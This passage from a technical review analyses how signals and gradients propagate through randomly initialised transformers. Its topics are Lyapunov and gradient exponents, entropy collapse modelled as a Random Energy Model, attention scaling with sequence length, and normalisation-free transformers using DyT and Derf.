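For λ_g they measured the squared gradient of a random projection of the output in networks of 16 blocks. The theory again agreed well with the measurements, including on a kink in the line λ_g = 0 near α = 0.5 and σ_w = 2.25. With 256 tokens, the two terms of the squared-derivative formula are about equal at that point, which probably explains the kink. The theory and the measurements differed most at large attention scales, where the measured exponent also fluctuated most.

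Another test tracked the whole distributions of q and ρ through 16 blocks, with n = 256 and d = 64, in one network from each phase (σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 5). The predicted averages closely matched the measurements in every block, with a small bias in the norms at greater depth. The spread of the norms stayed about the same, while the spread of the similarities changed. The similarities were close to Gaussian at first, but in later blocks 1 − ρ was roughly log-normal (its logarithm was roughly Gaussian). Such a distribution has a long tail of large values, so its mean lies above its typical value. It arises when each block multiplies 1 − ρ by a random factor, and predicting how wide it becomes requires a finite-width theory.

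This test is harder than it seems because n = 256 tokens in d = 64 dimensions cannot form the regular simplex that the theory assumes. Equal overlaps below 1 between 256 vectors require at least 256 dimensions. In 64 dimensions, the overlaps can match the simplex only on average, and for random tokens they scatter by about 1/√64, or 0.125. The theory still predicts the averages well, which suggests that exact symmetry is unnecessary. The small width may also move the boundary slightly. Caesar's estimate for fully connected tanh networks implies that a width of 64 would raise the critical σ_w² by about 0.13, which is small next to a critical value of 4 or more.

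Cowsik and colleagues also tested an asymmetric start by dividing the tokens into two groups, with a similarity of 0.75 within each group and 0.5 between groups, and passing them through a random network with σ_w = 2. The ratio of the two similarities approached 1 as depth increased. This justifies the symmetric theory, but it also means that a deep random network loses the group structure of its input. With a causal mask, which breaks the symmetry permanently, the measured exponents kept the same general layout, but both zero lines moved to smaller α and σ_w.

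### Predicting the test loss on Food-101

The training experiment used Food-101, a dataset of photographs of 101 kinds of food. The network had 16 blocks with tanh MLPs and a width of 64. Its input was an image reduced to 128 × 128 pixels and split into 64 patches, plus one extra token from which it predicted the class. Each run lasted 15 epochs with Adam at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, a batch size of 256 and no dropout. Cowsik and colleagues varied α up to 0.95 and σ_w from 0.2 to 4 across runs. The worst runs ended with a loss of about 4.6, or ln 101, which is the loss of a network that guesses uniformly among the classes.

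The lowest loss that any run reached at each value of λ_g formed a V with its minimum at λ_g = 0. Some runs with λ_g = 0 still had a high loss, so a zero gradient exponent was not enough for success. The plot against λ_a looked the same. They then fitted the loss with a formula that takes the maximum over weighted values of |λ_a| and |λ_g|, learning the weights and a constant from the data. The fit was tight at low losses, and the loss rose steadily with distance from the point where both exponents are zero until it levelled off at ln 101. They concluded that λ_a = λ_g = 0 is necessary and sufficient for the lowest loss, and that the loss depends on the initial settings almost entirely through the two exponents.

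The V shape is good evidence that initialising far from either boundary hurts training in this network. It also makes sense that the two exponents predict loss better together than separately, because each detects a different failure. The experiment does not support the stronger conclusions.

The experiment varied only two settings, α and σ_w, which determine both exponents. Over most of the range, the exponents also determine the settings, so any quantity that depends on α and σ_w can be written as a function of the exponents. The experiment shows that for the test loss this function has a simple shape. Testing whether only the exponents matter would require changing something else, such as the depth, the activation function or the individual branch scales, and checking whether networks with equal exponents still reach equal losses. The paper also fitted its weights to the losses it was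 explaining and reported no predictions for runs left out of the fit.

The score variance v would be especially informative, because neither exponent depends on it. A network with nearly uniform attention and one whose tokens each attend to a single other token have identical exponents if they differ only in v. If large v harms training, as it does when attention concentrates on a few arbitrary tokens, the harm cannot be detected from λ_a and λ_g.

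Sufficiency also fails at α = 0, where both exponents are exactly zero because every block passes its input through unchanged. The token that predicts the class then receives nothing from the image, so the loss cannot fall below what guessing achieves while α stays at zero. The sweep included only positive values of α, and Adam can enlarge the weights of a weak branch within 15 epochs. Still, the zero lines of the two exponents meet near α = 0, so the recommended region lies next to a point where the network cannot learn. How close to zero α can be set depends on how quickly training strengthens the branches, which cannot be calculated from the initial weights alone.

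Every network in the test had 16 blocks. In theory, distances and gradients change by factors like e^(λL), so the range of harmless exponents should narrow in proportion to 1/L. An exponent of 0.06 changes a squared quantity by a factor of 2.6 over 16 blocks and about 400 over 100 blocks. Schoenholz and colleagues tested the corresponding prediction for fully connected networks at many depths. Without such a test for transformers, the fitted weights on |λ_a| and |λ_g| are supported only at 16 blocks.

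### Use in larger models

The result does not transfer directly to standard pre-norm transformers, whose skip scale is 1, because small differences and gradients there change as powers of depth. Both exponents therefore tend to zero for any weight variance as the number of blocks grows, so requiring them to be zero does not rule any out. Initialisations differ only in which powers of depth they give, or in what happens within a fixed number of blocks.

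These ideas have nonetheless been used in training large models. According to *Attention's forward pass and Frank-Wolfe* (Alcalde, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet, 2025), the Allen Institute for AI used scaling laws derived by Cowsik and colleagues for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, its family of open language models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes these models, which have 32 and 40 layers and widths of 4,096 and 5,120. Their new initialisation gives every weight a standard deviation of 0.02. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues compared growth exponents at initialisation under this scheme and their earlier one across a range of widths. The new exponents were closer to zero, and training was steadier in a test setting.

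This supports the qualitative advice to keep exponents small, in models far larger than the 16-block image classifier, but it does not test the loss formula. OLMo 2 has causal attention, a SwiGLU MLP and a skip scale of 1, and it normalises the output of each branch before adding it to the stream. Every branch therefore starts with an output variance of 1 regardless of the size of its weights, which removes the link between σ_w and branch strength that the phase diagram depends on. Walsh and colleagues also normalised queries and keys and made other changes for stability, so the smooth training of the final models is little evidence about the initialisation alone.

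Growth exponents describe how a signal's size changes with depth, whereas λ_a describes how fast nearby vectors separate. In November 2026, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* still listed measuring a finite-depth Lyapunov exponent in language models as an open problem. The Food-101 sweep thus remains the main direct evidence that λ_a and λ_g at initialisation predict a transformer's final loss.

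## Long sequences: when the softmax sum stops averaging out

Neither of Cowsik and colleagues' exponents depends on v, the variance of the attention scores, and their annealed approximation is least reliable around v = log n (natural logarithm). Giorlandino and Goldt studied this range by letting the scores grow with the sequence length and asking when the softmax denominator, a sum of n random terms, stops being close to its expected value. For very long sequences they found a sharp threshold. Below it, each token spreads its attention so widely that the layer returns the plain average of the sequence. Above it, in a state called *entropy collapse*, each token attends to a handful of others, determined by the random weights.

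### An attention row as a Random Energy Model

The physicist Bernard Derrida introduced the Random Energy Model around 1980 as a very simple model of a disordered material. A system of N particles with two states each has 2^N possible configurations. The model draws each configuration's energy independently from a Gaussian distribution whose variance is proportional to N. The system is in a given configuration with probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). When the system is hot, the probability spreads over an enormous number of configurations. Below a certain temperature, a few configurations with the lowest energies hold most of the probability.

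A row of the attention matrix has the same form. The n tokens correspond to the configurations, each score corresponds to −energy/temperature, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At initialisation the scores are Gaussian, like the energies. Lucibello and Mézard had already used this correspondence for models of associative memory, and Giorlandino and Goldt applied it to transformers.

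In Derrida's model, the variance of the energies is proportional to N and so to the logarithm of the number of configurations. The equivalent for attention is a score variance proportional to log n. For normalised tokens, this defines the score scale β:

v = β² log n.

To obtain a chosen β, one draws the query and key weights with variance β√(log n)/d. If the weights stay fixed as the sequence gets longer, v does not change and β slowly falls.

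### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the tokens are perpendicular and normalised, so that the n scores in a row are independent. The number of scores near x log n is then roughly

n · exp(−(x log n)² / (2β² log n)) = n^(1 − x²/(2β²)).

On average, about n^(1 − x²/(2β²)) of the n scores are near x log n. Each of these adds about n^x to the softmax sum, so together they add about n^(1 + x − x²/(2β²)). This is largest at x = β², so the expected sum comes almost entirely from scores near β² log n, well above the typical score of zero.

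A row may not contain any scores that high. The expected number of scores near x log n drops to one at x = √2 β, so the largest of the n scores is about √2 β log n. The scores that determine the expected value exist in a typical row only if β² is smaller than √2 β, which means

β < √2 ≈ 1.41.

When β is above √2, the expected value of the sum depends on scores so large that almost no row contains them. The law of large numbers then fails, and the few largest terms make up most of the sum. With n = 1,000 and β = 2, for example, the expected value depends on scores near 28, while the largest score in a typical row is below 20.

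The same argument shows when the central limit theorem fails. The variance of the sum depends on exp(2a), where a is a score, and the average of exp(2a) comes from scores near 2β² log n. Scores that large occur only if 2β² < √2 β, which means β < 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, half the previous threshold. Between 0.71 and 1.41 the sum still settles on its expected value, but its fluctuations are not Gaussian. Giorlandino and Goldt take this second threshold from Ben Arous, Bogachev and Molchanov's 2005 paper on sums of random exponentials.

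When tokens overlap, the part of the score common to the whole row cancels in the softmax, as in the uniform-attention calculation, which leaves a variance of β²q(q − p) log n. The general threshold is therefore

β_c = √(2/(q(q − p))).

For normalised tokens this threshold is √(2/(1 − ρ)), which is 1.41 at ρ = 0, 2 at ρ = 0.5 and 4.5 at ρ = 0.9. If all layers have the same weight variance, the first layer is the closest to entropy collapse because its tokens are the least alike. Without normalisation, the threshold would fall in proportion to 1/q as the activations grow, so Giorlandino and Goldt consider layer normalisation crucial for preventing entropy collapse.

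### The two phases

The *inverse participation ratio* Y = Σ_t A_st², the sum of a row's squared attention weights, measures how concentrated the row is. A row that attends equally to k tokens has Y = 1/k, so 1/Y is the effective number of tokens that receive attention.

Its value follows from the expected logarithm of the softmax sum. Let F(β) be that expected logarithm divided by log n. For perpendicular tokens, the counting argument gives F = 1 + β²/2 below the threshold, where the sum equals its expected value, and F = √2 β above it, where the largest term dominates. An identity for Gaussian variables known as Stein's lemma gives

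dF/dβ = β(1 − Y),

with Y averaged over the random weights. Below the threshold dF/dβ is β, so Y is zero. Above it dF/dβ is √2, so Y = 1 − √2/β. For overlapping tokens the result is

Y = 0 if β < β_c,  Y = 1 − β_c/β if β > β_c.

Giorlandino and Goldt obtained F with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics that can handle the correlated scores. At β = 1.8, which they use in their experiments, perpendicular tokens give Y = 0.21. Each token then attends to the equivalent of about five others, however long the sequence is.

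Y also determines how attention changes the similarity between tokens. Before the skip connection, the layer maps

q → σ_V² [p + (q − p)Y],  p → σ_V² p,

so the cosine similarity becomes ρ/[ρ + (1 − ρ)Y]. Below the threshold this is 1, which is rank collapse in a single layer. Above it, the similarity becomes

ρ / (1 − √(2(1 − ρ))/β).

Tokens that enter the layer at ρ = 0.5, where β_c = 2, leave it at ρ = 0.83 for β = 2.5, 0.67 for β = 4 and 0.57 for β = 8. Larger scores make attention merge tokens less, because each output copies a few tokens instead of averaging all of them, but even very large scores do not push tokens apart.

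The overlap p changes only by the factor σ_V², because two different tokens rarely attend to the same few others. Giorlandino and Goldt support this step with an approximation and a check at very small and very large β. It should hold in the limit of long sequences for any fixed ρ below 1, but nearly parallel tokens in a short sequence do attend to the same others.

For perpendicular tokens, the annealed approximation instead predicts Y = 1/(1 + n^(1 − β²)), which in a long sequence jumps from 0 to 1 at β = 1. This threshold is too low, and the predicted collapse is too sudden and too complete. The error comes from the average of exp(2a), which above β = 0.71 depends on scores that don't occur in a typical row. Cowsik and colleagues' exponents, calculated near ρ = 1, are not affected by this error.

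### Sequences of realistic length

The threshold is sharp only for infinitely long sequences. Giorlandino and Goldt expect their formulas to be accurate up to about β_c/2 and to become gradually less accurate between β_c/2 and β_c. By the counting argument, Y for perpendicular tokens falls with length as n^(β² − 1) when β is below 0.71. Between 0.71 and 1.41 the largest score dominates the sum of squares, and Y falls only as n^(−(√2 − β)²), apart from logarithmic factors. At β = 1.2 this is about n^(−0.05), so Y would still be far from its limit of zero at a million tokens.

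The sequence also has to be long compared with 1/ρ before the similarity reaches 1, because the update formula gives a similarity near 1 only if Y is much smaller than ρ. The first layer receives nearly perpendicular tokens, and an earlier section showed that a layer gives such tokens a similarity of about e^(−v) = n^(−β²). For n = 1,024 and β = 0.5 this is 0.18, far from collapse even though β is well below the threshold. The limit is more accurate for later layers, which receive tokens with more overlap.

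Giorlandino and Goldt simulated a single attention layer with d = 512 and n = 1,024 over a range of β and ρ. The measured similarities reproduced the two phases qualitatively, with visible deviations around the threshold. These deviations persisted in a separate simulation of Y with 100,000 tokens. *Attention over noisy examples* (2026) supports attributing them to finite length rather than errors in the theory. It studies a memory network that retrieves stored patterns through a softmax, and compares simulated weights with the participation ratio that the Random Energy Model predicts for a finite number of terms. Simulations of different sizes fell on the predicted curve with no adjustable parameter.

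### Query and key gradients

Noci and colleagues had found that query and key gradients vanish when the tokens are identical. According to Giorlandino and Goldt, these gradients also vanish for diverse tokens if β is below the threshold and the sequence is long. They derive that the expected squared size of the query gradient, multiplied by n/(d²√log n), is proportional to

β q(q − p) [(q − p)(Y − 2Y₃) + pY²],

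where Y₃ is the sum of the cubed attention weights. The factor q − p reproduces the earlier result. The bracket is new, and it goes to zero below the threshold because Y and Y₃ do. When a token averages over thousands of others, a small change in its query shifts a little weight among them in a way that hardly moves the average.

They measured the query gradient for sequences of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens and widths of 256 to 1,024. After rescaling by the predicted factor, the curves coincided, and the gradients were close to zero for β below about 0.7. The rescaling includes a factor of 1/n that they assumed, and only these measurements confirm it.

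Above the threshold, the published formula gives a negative squared gradient for perpendicular tokens, which is impossible, because Y − 2Y₃ equals −Y² in the Random Energy Model. The paper's derivation gives (q − p)Y² for the last term, not the published pY². That term should also use the average of Y², which is larger than the square of the average because Y differs from row to row above the threshold, however long the sequence is. With both corrections, the bracket for q = 1 and p = 0 becomes Y(1 − Y)/3, which is positive. The conclusion for small β is unaffected, since every term vanishes there.

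A small β makes the query and key gradients vanish, while a large β causes entropy collapse, which skip connections cannot prevent. Giorlandino and Goldt point out that a small β can still work with skip connections, because the vanishing-gradient result assumes equal overlaps between all pairs of tokens. Skip connections carry a gradient to the embeddings in the first backward pass, whatever β is, so the first update makes the overlaps unequal and the result no longer applies.

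The explanation is plausible, but it was not tested separately and may not be needed for real sequences. With n = 512 and β = 0.1, Y is about 1/480 rather than zero, so the queries and keys receive a small gradient from the start. Noci and colleagues argued that an adaptive optimiser such as Adam enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients.

### What happened in training

Giorlandino and Goldt trained their networks to fill in hidden tokens, 15 per cent of the total, in TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. The first test used a single block with one attention head and a width of 768, and varied only the initial β. When β started small, the attention entropy (a measure of how many tokens receive attention) changed during training and the loss fell. When β started large, the entropy quickly fell close to zero and the network failed to learn well. Lowering the learning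 rate from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁴ reduced the damage, so the harm depends on the size of the updates as well as on the initial weights.

The second test used deep post-norm networks modelled on BERT, with a width of 600 and six heads. The theory predicts that they train only if β is below √2, the threshold for the first layer, and the factor α that multiplies the skip path around each attention layer is large enough for the depth.

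| Blocks | β | Skip factor α | Prediction | Result after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 0.02 | 1.5 and 2 | trainable | trained |
| 60 | about 0.02 | 1 | rank collapse | failed |
| 12 | 1.8 | 1, 1.5 and 2 | entropy collapse | failed |

All six outcomes matched the predictions. The networks with large β had only 12 blocks so that rank collapse could not be the reason for their failure.

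The effect of a modest change in α compounds over 60 blocks. According to the formulas, with the value variance of 0.2 in these networks, each attention layer multiplies ρ/(1 − ρ) by 1 + 0.2/α². Over 60 blocks, this gives a factor of about 56,000 for α = 1, 170 for α = 1.5 and 19 for α = 2.

The experiment does not locate the threshold because its two values of β are far apart. A network initialised at β = 1.2 or 1.6 would be a sharper test. In the single-block runs, performance worsened as β rose, which is consistent with either a threshold or a gradual loss of trainability. The theory's predictions about rank collapse have better support because the measured similarities follow the predicted curves layer by layer.

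### Gain-controlled attention

Subtracting the mean value vector of the sequence from each attention output removes the part that all tokens share. This is equivalent to subtracting 1/n from every attention weight, the remedy that Nait Saada and colleagues proposed. Giorlandino and Goldt call the result *gain-controlled attention*, after a similar mechanism in neuroscience, and extend their recursion to it:

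q → σ_V² (q − p)Y + α²q,  p → α²p.

The attention layer no longer adds to the overlap, so it cannot raise the similarity at any β. The MLPs still can, because ReLU makes tokens more alike. The paper recommends combining gain control with MLPs at the edge of chaos to carry a signal through unlimited depth. With ordinary attention, tanh MLPs in the chaotic phase could keep tokens distinct over 200 layers, but gradients explode in that phase.

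In a 30-block post-norm network with one head, a width of 480 and a skip factor of 1, again trained on TinyStories, the network learned with gain-controlled attention but not with ordinary attention. The paper describes this result as preliminary. Training lasted half an epoch, and the comparison did not include an ordinary network with a larger skip factor, which had made 60 blocks trainable in the earlier test.

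Attention initially outputs almost nothing at ordinary scales, as in Nait Saada and colleagues' version, so the network begins as a stack of MLPs that process each token separately. Training has to build up the exchange of information between tokens, and half an epoch on simple stories is weak evidence of how well that works in larger models.

### Ordinary initialisation and the threshold

Ordinary networks start far below β = √2. Giorlandino and Goldt put the standard initialisation of their 60-block network at β ≈ 0.02, but their own definition gives about 0.1 for 512 tokens, because weights of standard deviation 0.02 and a width of 600 give the scores a standard deviation of 0.24. Even starting from β ≈ 0.1, the weights would have to be almost four times as large to reach the threshold.

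The same calculation gives the following values for other networks, assuming normalised inputs.

| Weight standard deviation | Width | Sequence length | Score standard deviation | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 600 | 512 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 768 | 196 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 1/√d | any | 1,000 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 1/√d | any | 100,000 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.02 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1.64 | 0.57 |
| 0.02 | 10,200 | 4,096 | 4.08 | 1.41 |

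With a fixed score variance, β falls as the sequence grows and the softmax sum averages out better, so longer sequences alone do not cause entropy collapse. This supports the uniform-attention calculations in earlier sections, which only require Y to be small. Greater width is a more likely cause, because a fixed weight standard deviation of 0.02 gives wider models larger scores. For 4,096 tokens, β passes half the threshold at a width of about 5,100 and the full threshold at about 10,200, unless the model normalises its queries and keys.

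### Entropy collapse during training

The term "entropy collapse" comes from work on training rather than initialisation. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) tracked the entropy of the attention weights, averaged over tokens, heads and examples, in models for vision, translation, speech and language. Sharp drops in entropy coincided with oscillating or diverging losses. When they doubled the learning rate of a well-tuned vision transformer, the entropy fell close to zero in every layer and training diverged.

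To test whether low entropy causes the instability, they multiplied all attention scores by ten partway through training a vision transformer on ImageNet. When they did this at epoch 10, during learning-rate warmup, the entropy of the first block dropped sharply and training became unstable. The *sharpness* of the loss, its largest curvature in any direction, rose above the level at which gradient descent remains stable. At epoch 50 the same change did less harm, and the network recovered, but its final accuracy was lower than that of an undisturbed network.

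In the untrained network of width 768 from the table, multiplying the scores by ten would raise β from 0.13 to 1.3, just short of the threshold. But by epoch 10 the weights are no longer independent random numbers, so the theory does not predict the effect. The intervention is good evidence that a sudden increase in the scores can destabilise training, but it does not fully isolate concentrated attention as the cause, because it also makes the gradients that pass through the scores ten times as large.

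Zhai and colleagues proved a lower bound on attention entropy that falls exponentially as the largest singular value of the query-key weights rises. They also argued that Adam can increase this singular value rapidly in wide matrices, because the largest singular value of a single update grows with the square root of the width. A network can therefore reach entropy collapse from an ordinary initialisation. Their method, σReparam, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplies it by one learned number, which starts at 1. Across eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up, seven of the eight standard networks diverged. With σReparam and no layer normalisation, all eight converged, to an average accuracy of 81.4 per cent. The method also made it possible to train post-norm translation models with 100 encoder and 100 decoder layers. Because σReparam changes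 every linear layer, these gains may not all come from its effect on attention.

Low attention entropy does not harm a trained model if its heads concentrate on tokens that matter. In an untrained network, the random weights determine which tokens the heads favour, and Giorlandino and Goldt argue that unlearning such a pattern would take prohibitively long.

### Why other analyses arrive at log n

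Some language models for long texts multiply their attention scores by a factor that grows with the sequence length n. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists this factor as log n for Qwen, SSMax and SWAN-GPT, and (log n)² for YaRN. In its theory, the critical rate is log n, while Giorlandino and Goldt find that the threshold grows as √log n.

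Chen and colleagues replaced the query, key and value matrices by the identity. The score between two tokens is then their cosine similarity times a multiplier M, so a token always has its highest score with itself. If all pairs have similarity ρ, a token's own term in the softmax sum is e^M, and the other n − 1 terms add up to about n e^(Mρ). The two are equal when

M = log n / (1 − ρ).

When M is below the boundary, attention averages all tokens and, without a skip connection, merges them in one layer. The gradient through the attention layer also goes to zero as the sequence grows. When M is above the boundary, every token attends only to itself and the layer does nothing, but the gradient does not vanish. At the boundary, the similarity between tokens rises from ρ to 4ρ/(1 + 3ρ), for example from 0.5 to 0.8.

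They proved a similar result for tokens whose similarities only need to lie within a fixed range. In simulations of a single layer, the transition was sharp when d was large and blurred when d was small. By the same theorem, YaRN's (log n)² scaling becomes too large as n grows, so the theory gives more support to the methods that use log n.

The two models give different rates because the highest score stands out by a different amount in each. In both, attention concentrates when the largest term of the softmax sum is as large as all the others together. With the identity matrices, the gap between the highest score and the rest is M(1 − ρ), which grows with n only if M does, so M must be of order log n. The largest of n standard Gaussian scores is about √(2 log n), which already grows with n, so a multiplier of order √log n is enough.

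In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) found another rate by fixing the query and drawing the keys at random on a sphere in d dimensions. With a multiplier M, the softmax can only distinguish keys whose squared distances to the query differ by at least about 1/M, so the query attends to all keys within a radius of about 1/√M. There are roughly n M^(−(d−1)/2) such keys, and this number drops to about one when M reaches n^(2/(d−1)).

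| Scores | Multiplier at the threshold | Where attention goes above it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian numbers (Giorlandino and Goldt) | √log n | A few random tokens |
| Highest for the token itself, by a fixed margin (Chen and colleagues) | log n | The token itself |
| Closeness to random keys in a fixed dimension (Bruno and colleagues) | n^(2/(d−1)) | The nearest key |

Bruno and colleagues confirmed their rate in simulations with d = 5, where the rate is √n. At a width of several hundred, the exponent of n is almost zero, and the formula describes keys so close to the query that no real sequence would contain one by chance. The formula may still be useful for trained models, whose keys can occupy far fewer dimensions than the width.

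The Gaussian model is right for a new network because the query and key matrices are independent, so no token tends to score higher than the others, not even a token scored against itself. After training, scores reflect learned similarities, and the appropriate rate has to be found empirically. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) derives it from the number of scores within a given distance of the highest one. This count reproduces both the Gaussian rate and that of Chen and colleagues. Applied to the scores of actual transformers, it gives a growth rate for the multiplier that agrees with the best rate in experiments, both when the multiplier is changed after training and when the model learns it.

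These thresholds all describe a single layer. Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, showed that many layers in a row can concentrate attention even when the scores vary much less. They applied the same attention rule repeatedly to random tokens, with d = n and no weight matrices. A single layer would need scores with a standard deviation of order √log n to concentrate its attention. With repetition, a fixed standard deviation was enough, regardless of sequence length, because tokens that attend to each other move closer together and then attend to each other even more. An untrained transformer lacks this feedback because each layer draws new query and key matrices, so a high score between two tokens in one layer doesn't make a high score between them more likely in the next. Training could introduce the feedback by aligning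 the matrices across layers.

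## Replacing layer normalisation with tanh-like functions

Layer normalisation gives every attention and MLP layer an input with q = 1, and most of the results so far depend on this. In 2025 two papers replaced layer normalisation with a fixed S-shaped function applied to each number separately, and the transformers trained about as well as normalised ones. Alekseev then extended the (q, p) recursion to these networks. He found that their gradients grow faster with depth than those of pre-norm networks, which should make deep versions harder to initialise.

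### Dynamic Tanh and Derf

For a single token, layer normalisation is a straight-line function, since it subtracts one number from every activation and divides by another. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) plots outputs against inputs for many tokens at once, in trained networks for images, speech and image generation. Tokens with large activations get a flatter line, and in the deeper layers the lines together form an S. About 99 per cent of the points lie on the nearly straight middle part of the S, and the rest are extreme values that normalisation has squashed.

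They therefore replaced each normalisation layer with *Dynamic Tanh* (DyT),

DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β,

where γ and β are the usual learned gain and offset. The single learned number α is here the slope of the curve at zero, not a branch scale. It starts at 0.5 except in language models.

Normalisation resembles a tanh-like function because it divides each coordinate by the root mean square of all d coordinates, including itself. If the others stay fixed, the result is nearly linear in a small coordinate and levels off for a very large one. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from a simplified form of layer normalisation by decoupling the coordinates in a related way.

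Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, then searched for a better function. The best they found was *Derf*, which uses the error function erf(αx + s) with a learned shift s. The error function is S-shaped like tanh but flattens sooner.

| Model and measure | Normalised | DyT | Derf |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet accuracy | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| ViT-L, ImageNet accuracy | 83.1% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
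| DiT-XL, distance of generated from real images (lower is better) | 19.9 | 20.8 | 18.9 |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters), validation loss | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| LLaMA 7B, training loss | 1.59 | 1.60 | – |
| LLaMA 70B, training loss | 1.45 | 1.45 | – |

DyT also cut the training time of the 7-billion-parameter model by 8 per cent. Chen, Lu and colleagues found that, after training, both DyT and Derf had a higher loss on the training data than normalisation in all ten models, so the gains in accuracy did not come from easier optimisation. They attribute the better test results to generalisation, because a fixed curve with a few learned numbers cannot adapt to each token.

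The squashing by tanh is essential. When Zhu and colleagues removed the tanh and kept only the multiplication by α, a ViT-B reached 61 per cent accuracy before training diverged.

### A measure of gradient amplification

Alekseev's calculation follows a quantity that Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, introduced for networks without attention. Let x be the residual stream at one depth and x′ the stream at a later depth. The *averaged partial Jacobian norm* is

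J = (1/(nd)) E[Σ (∂x′_si / ∂x_tj)²],

where the sum runs over all pairs of tokens s, t and coordinates i, j, and the expectation is over the random weights. If the gradient at the later depth has independent coordinates of equal size, J is the factor by which its expected squared length changes on the way back to the earlier depth. It is also the factor by which a small random change to the stream grows on the way forward.

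To find the factor for one MLP, add a small random change to the stream and follow it through the branch. The function that replaces normalisation, ψ, multiplies the change in each coordinate by its slope there. On average this multiplies the squared size by

D = E[ψ′(√q z)²],

with z a standard Gaussian variable. The first weight matrix multiplies it by σ_1², the ReLU passes half of it, and the second matrix multiplies it by σ_2². The branch therefore contributes c_mlp D, with c_mlp = σ_1²σ_2²/2 as before. The skip path contributes 1, and the cross term averages to zero, so

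J → (1 + c_mlp D) J.

Attention has almost no direct effect on the size of a random change. The change differs from token to token, and averaging n tokens leaves only 1/n of its squared size, so the factor is 1 + c_att D/n. Alekseev drops the c_att D/n term from the simplified recursion. Attention still has an indirect effect because it helps determine q.

### Power laws and stretched exponentials

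Layer normalisation divides every coordinate by √q, so D = 1/q. In a deep pre-norm network q grows by c_mlp + c_att per block, which makes the factor for block b

1 + ζ/b, with ζ = c_mlp / (c_mlp + c_att).

Multiplying these factors shows that J grows as b^ζ. At the standard initialisation, ζ is 0.189/0.283, or 0.67. It equals two thirds whenever all weights share one standard deviation, whatever its value, and the MLP is four times as wide as the stream, because c_mlp is then exactly twice c_att.

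The exponent applies only once the tokens are nearly parallel, which takes many blocks because 1 − ρ shrinks as b^(−1/3) at these weights. If the tokens start perpendicular, ρ is only about 0.7 after 128 blocks. At that depth, attention adds less than its maximum to q, and the local exponent is about 0.76.

Kedia and colleagues had found an exponent of about 1 for the same architecture. The two results are compatible because Kedia and colleagues allow gradients to be similar across tokens, and attention amplifies the part that tokens share. The calculation of J assumes that gradients are independent across tokens, so J can understate the growth of a real loss gradient.

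A tanh-like function treats a large stream differently. It passes changes only through coordinates that have not yet saturated, roughly those smaller than 1/α. If the coordinates are Gaussian with variance q, the fraction in that range falls as 1/√q, and so does the mean squared slope:

D ≈ C/√q,

where C is 2α/π for the error function and 0.53α for tanh. The stream itself still grows linearly, by some amount g per block, because the outputs of ψ approach ±1. The factor for block b is therefore 1 + c_mlp C/√(gb). Since the sum of 1/√k over the first b blocks is about 2√b,

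J ≈ exp(2 c_mlp C √(b/g)),

apart from a slowly varying power of b. This *stretched exponential* grows faster than any power of depth but more slowly than an ordinary exponential. For the error function with α = 1 at standard weights, it is about exp(0.5√b).

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, had already found this law in fully connected tanh networks with skip connections. When they trained such networks on MNIST, the largest weight variance that still gave the best accuracy fell in inverse proportion to depth. Doshi and colleagues called the regime *subcritical* and reserved *critical* for power-law growth. Alekseev showed that both laws still hold when attention is added, with different constants.

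These laws hold at large depth but can be misleading at ordinary depths. The full recursion, started from q = 0.5 and p = 0.25 with standard weights, gives the following values of J across the whole network.

| Blocks | Pre-norm | erf, α = 0.5 | erf, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 36 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| 128 | 21 | 26 | 280 |
| 1,000 | about 90 | about 10⁴ | about 10⁷ |

In a 12-block network, both erf versions amplify gradients less than pre-norm does. With α = 0.5, the erf network amplifies them more than pre-norm only after about 100 blocks. As depth increases further, the slope must keep shrinking to match pre-norm.

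The weight scale matters much more without normalisation. The exponent 2 c_mlp C √(b/g) is proportional to the square of the weights' standard deviation, so doubling every weight quadruples the exponent, whereas ζ stays the same.

The last layer before the output widens the gap because it multiplies the squared gradient by its own D, evaluated at the final q. After 128 blocks, this factor is about 0.03 for layer normalisation and 0.13 for the error function with α = 1. With a small α, the factor can be smaller for the error function than for layer normalisation.

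The recursion also suggests that tanh-like networks have an advantage, because their S-shaped curves lower the similarity ρ between token vectors. When the residual stream is large, a similarity of c becomes (2/π) arcsin c. In the pre-norm network ρ tends to 1, whereas in the tanh-like network ρ = 1 is unstable and, at standard weights, ρ tends to about 0.66. The tanh-like network is therefore protected from rank collapse, but its gradients grow faster, a trade-off like the one between the chaotic and ordered phases.

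### Measurements in a 128-block vision transformer

Alekseev also included Derf when he tested the pre-norm recursion on randomly initialised vision transformers. The whole Jacobian would take a lot of computation, so he estimated its squared norm from ten random probes per network and averaged over several draws of the weights. On artificial inputs that satisfy the symmetry assumption, the predicted and measured curves agreed closely for Derf at several slopes, as they did for pre-norm.

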